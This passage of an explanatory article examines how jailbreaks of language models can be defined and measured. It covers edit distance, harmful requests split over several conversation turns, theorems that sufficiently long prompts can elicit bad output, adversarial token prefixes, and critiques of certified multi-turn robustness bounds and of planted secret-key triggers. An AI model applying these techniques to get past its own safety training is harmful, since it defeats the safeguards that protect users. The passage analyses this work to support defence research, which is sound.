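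The distance then depends on an arbitrary starting point. The breakfast prompt is nine edits from "Give me the pancake recipe" but only one from "Which steps turn flour, milk and eggs into lunch?" If the attacker may start anywhere, the distance is 0 whenever a failing prompt exists. An attacker with the model's weights may not need to edit the prompt, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

Without a natural distance limit, researchers also lose a useful check on attacks. With images, an attacker with no distance limit can always succeed by swapping in another picture, so a failed attack suggests that the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often fail even when they can change the prompt in any way.

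### Rewording and added text

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful prompt that makes the model fulfil the prompt's original purpose. They compare the reply with the original prompt, because the transformed one may look completely different. Of the 34 attack methods they list, 23 work on whole prompts, 8 on individual tokens and 3 on both. With most of these methods, an attacker has no reason to keep the number of edits low.

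A prompt can grow until it fills the model's input window, whereas the distance between two images of the same size is limited because pixel values are bounded. An edit distance of 2,000 doesn't indicate safety if an attacker can make all 2,000 edits with one paste. The erase-and-check defense has the same weakness, because an attacker can exceed its length limit by one token with no extra effort.

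Conversely, a small edit can change what a request means. "Give me the waffle recipe" is one edit from the refused pancake request, and the assistant may answer it. A safety detector certified for all single edits of the pancake request would have to flag the waffle request too. Changes in meaning like this one limited how many edits Chen and colleagues' certificates could cover.

### Changes spread over a conversation

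An attacker could also ask the assistant how much flour to use, then how much milk, then how hot the pan should be. Each question is ordinary, and no single reply contains the recipe. Rando and colleagues mention this kind of splitting as one reason "never produce harmful output" is hard to define. To include such attacks, the failure set would have to contain whole conversations instead of prompts.

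We then need a new rule for counting edits to measure distance. An attacker who asks five questions of four words each adds 20 words to the assistant's input, but the assistant's five replies, which the attacker didn't write, also become part of that input. Counting each message separately gives at most four insertions per message, while counting the whole conversation gives a total that grows with every harmless exchange.

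### How long a prompt is long enough?

If prompts can be any length, it matters whether a long enough one always works. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that it does, under certain assumptions. They describe the model's text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

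The weight α is the bad component's share before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt changes the shares in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis:

odds of the bad component = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)

Sentences that the bad component would typically write increase the last ratio. The theorem assumes that each of them raises its logarithm by more than β on average, so the odds grow roughly exponentially with the number of sentences. Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's average score is never above some negative number γ. There is then a prompt that pushes the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and it needs only this many sentences:

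(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, four sentences are enough if α is one in a million, and seven if it is one in a trillion. Making the bad component a million times rarer adds only three sentences. If the service draws 1,000 replies and shows only the best one, the attacker needs at most two more sentences.

One can write any distribution as a mixture, so the theorem depends on its other assumptions. The bad component has to behave badly after every possible prompt, and it has to stay distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt gets. Softmax gives every harmful reply a positive probability, but that doesn't establish either condition. The theorem also doesn't apply if training removes the bad component completely.

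Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. They estimated from the first few sentences that about three would be enough to change the chat model's behaviour, and it changed at roughly that point. A standard safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Their estimate of β was five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

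A related theorem covers conversations. If the model starts by refusing, its refusals become part of the text and strengthen the good component, so the guarantee requires extra text from the user, roughly in proportion to the length of the replies. All these lengths are upper bounds, so a shorter attack may work, and the extra text doesn't mean that conversations are safer. The bounds are counted in sentences of unspecified length, so they don't translate into a number of tokens. They also apply only to the next sentence the model writes.

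*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) later replaced some of these assumptions. It models longer replies instead of single sentences, and it limits the attacker by meaning. It splits a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. The paper proves that jailbreaks remain possible if the model's replies stay mostly relevant and safety training leaves harmful answers among its possible outputs. Limiting the attacker to rewording the query is more realistic than limiting the number of edits, but it provides no scale. If every rewording counts as distance 0, the distance to a jailbreak is 0 when one of them works and infinite when none does.

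Without making assumptions about good and bad components, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that GPT-style transformers can produce any output from some input, for almost all values of their weights. But the inputs are continuous vectors, most of which correspond to no token. The result doesn't carry over to a model that reads a prompt of tokens and writes its reply one token at a time. Even where it holds, finding the right input may be computationally infeasible.

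### What a few added tokens can do

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for sequences of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, and each model generated a single token with greedy decoding.

| Chosen token | Share reached with at most ten added tokens |
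|---|---|
| The one that really comes next in the passage | over 97% for all three models |
| One of the 75 that the model considered most likely | at least 85% for all three models |
| One drawn at random from the model's whole ranking | 46% for Falcon-7B |

The first figure is not very surprising, because many of these tokens probably ranked near the top already. The random tokens are more informative. Some of the least likely ones became the most likely after four or fewer additions, and among the tokens that the search brought to the top, the number of additions was almost unrelated to the original ranking. A low probability of a bad output is therefore poor evidence that the output is many edits away.

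Each successful search gives an upper bound of at most ten insertions, but Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that their searches can show only which outputs are reachable.

They also proved a lower bound, but for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position depends partly on the fixed text and partly on the added tokens. Let v be the size of the part that comes from the fixed text and points away from the desired output, computed before anything is added. Let c be a cap on how much of it one added token can cancel. Then k added tokens can't produce the desired output if:

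v > k × c

This calculation is the same as dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. But the cap c grows exponentially with the size of the layer's query and key weights, so it may be too large to rule out much. A jailbreak also has to steer many layers and a whole reply, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, study what users can reach over several turns, using random samples instead of a search. They draw sequences of user messages at random and record the outcomes. If there are N possible outcomes, the sample contains every outcome with a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as the number of samples is at least N and at least:

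ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

If each conversation is either harmful or harmless, a sample of 368 is enough to detect, with 95% confidence, any outcome that has a probability of at least 1%. If none of the 368 is harmful, harmful conversations probably make up less than 1% of those drawn the same way. But an attacker doesn't draw conversations at random and needs to find only one that is harmful.

*GenCtrl* nevertheless calls an outcome unreachable with high probability if it is missing from the sample. *Controllable AI* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for Google's Gemma3-4B. After five turns of feedback, users could reliably reach barely half of the output range, and the paper describes the outputs missing from the sample as provably out of reach. The guarantee shows only that such outputs are rare under the chosen distribution of messages. Cheng and colleagues also found that results varied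 a lot between models and tasks.

### Should researchers study smaller problems?

Rando and colleagues argue that after a decade of work, researchers still haven't solved robustness to small pixel changes, and that jailbreaks are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A certified defence needs a formally defined set of failures and a limit on the attacker, and jailbreaks have neither. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful text may produce harmful output without revealing a new weakness.

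Researchers could impose artificial limits on attacks, such as a fixed-length prefix or a small number of changes to a sentence. Rando and colleagues observe that the field has mostly avoided this to study realistic attackers. They see value in both kinds of work, as long as researchers make clear which kind they are doing. Attacks on vaguely defined problems can expose real dangers, but Rando and colleagues think scientific understanding requires formal sub-problems. They see little hope of solving the broader problems if researchers can't solve these.

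Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. One of their proposals is to test for a narrow kind of harm that a simple program can detect, such as the use of slurs. This avoids the errors that come with using a language model as a judge. Another is to train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and to challenge attackers to extract the key.

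The second proposal would plant a failure at a known distance, which is needed to test an attack's upper bounds. The distance to the nearest failure could still be lower, since some input shorter than the trigger might also make the model release the key.

Schwinn and colleagues also discuss the main objection, that progress on such problems may not make real systems safer. Some image classifiers withstood small pixel changes but failed when the colours changed. People, not automated attacks, found simple changes of wording or tone that got past most leading language models of the time. Real services also combine a model with filters and monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out. A narrow bracket on the hidden-key problem would show that the attacks and proofs work well, but it would show little about how hard a chat model is to jailbreak.

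### A certificate for conversations

Other researchers keep the realistic failure set and restrict the attacker. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) do this for conversations in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. Each of the attacker's messages must stay within five character edits of a reference message. If the model remains safe in each turn with probability at least p, whatever has been said before, it remains safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this lower bound is 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty.

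To improve on this, Liu and colleagues introduce a condition called safety persistence. It holds if, with probability at least b in each turn, the conversation remains safe and also keeps a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. The bound is then b^k, which is at best equal to the simple bound, because remaining safe and keeping some distance is never more likely than just remaining safe. Liu and colleagues present b^k as an improvement when b is greater than p, which can't happen with the true probabilities. Their estimates for LLaMA-2, 0.79 for b and 0.78 for p, are possible only because both come from samples.

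They also group conversations into four clusters by their embeddings, bound the risk within and between clusters, and combine this with persistence. Their derivation implies that the combined formula can't give a higher result than the clusters alone if both use the same estimates. But for LLaMA-2 over five turns, they report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for the clusters alone.

The table shows the combined results. In the escalating conversations, a fixed series of messages moves step by step from a harmless topic to a harmful request.

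| Model | Turns | Reported lower bound on safety | Safe under small edits | Safe in escalating conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.55 | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.32 | 73% | 62% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0.36 | 66% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 0.02 | 30% | 22% |

A more basic problem is that the lower bounds are estimates, not proven bounds. They rest on about 100 random samples per cluster. A sample can bound the average risk over random edits, but the definition requires the worst permitted edit, which so small a sample can easily miss. The bounds also depend on a safety check that, by default, uses a list of refusal phrases and forbidden words.

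Observed safety was higher than the reported bound in every test. Liu and colleagues take this as confirming the bound, but a stronger attack could push safety below it. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to escalating conversations. It wouldn't protect the pancake recipe either, because the attacker's questions about flour and milk may differ from every reference message by more than five characters.

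### Can a distance based on meaning support a proof?

Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between sentence embeddings instead of counting characters. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, so "Give me the pancake recipe" and the breakfast prompt could be close even though they share no words. Liu and colleagues don't provide a method for certifying a single turn under this distance, which the framework would need.

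Upper bounds on embedding distance would be easy to obtain, because anyone who finds a failing prompt can measure how far its embedding is from that of the original request. Proving a lower bound would be much harder, because the region around the request contains texts of every length, which nobody can list. A chat model also takes tokens as input, not the sentence embedding, so limiting the embedding doesn't directly limit any of the model's internal values.

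Casadio and colleagues avoided this difficulty because their classifier received only the sentence embedding as input. A safety detector could work the same way. If a verifier proved that the detector flags every vector within some radius of the pancake request's embedding, the detector would flag every rewording whose embedding falls within that radius, however many words had changed. The radius would be a valid lower bound on a distance that reflects differences in meaning better than any count of edits.

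The attacker would then look for a rewording that the chat model understands but the embedding places far away. Embeddings allow such rewordings. Similarly, Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around known harmful examples, and for their Llama detector the boxes missed most of the new ones. Enlarging the region would capture more rewordings, but it would also include harmless requests, such as the one for waffles. People could judge similarity of meaning better than an embedding does, but a verifier can't analyse their judgement. A proof would therefore hold only for the embedding's distance, and only tests on real rewordings could show how well that distance matches meaning.
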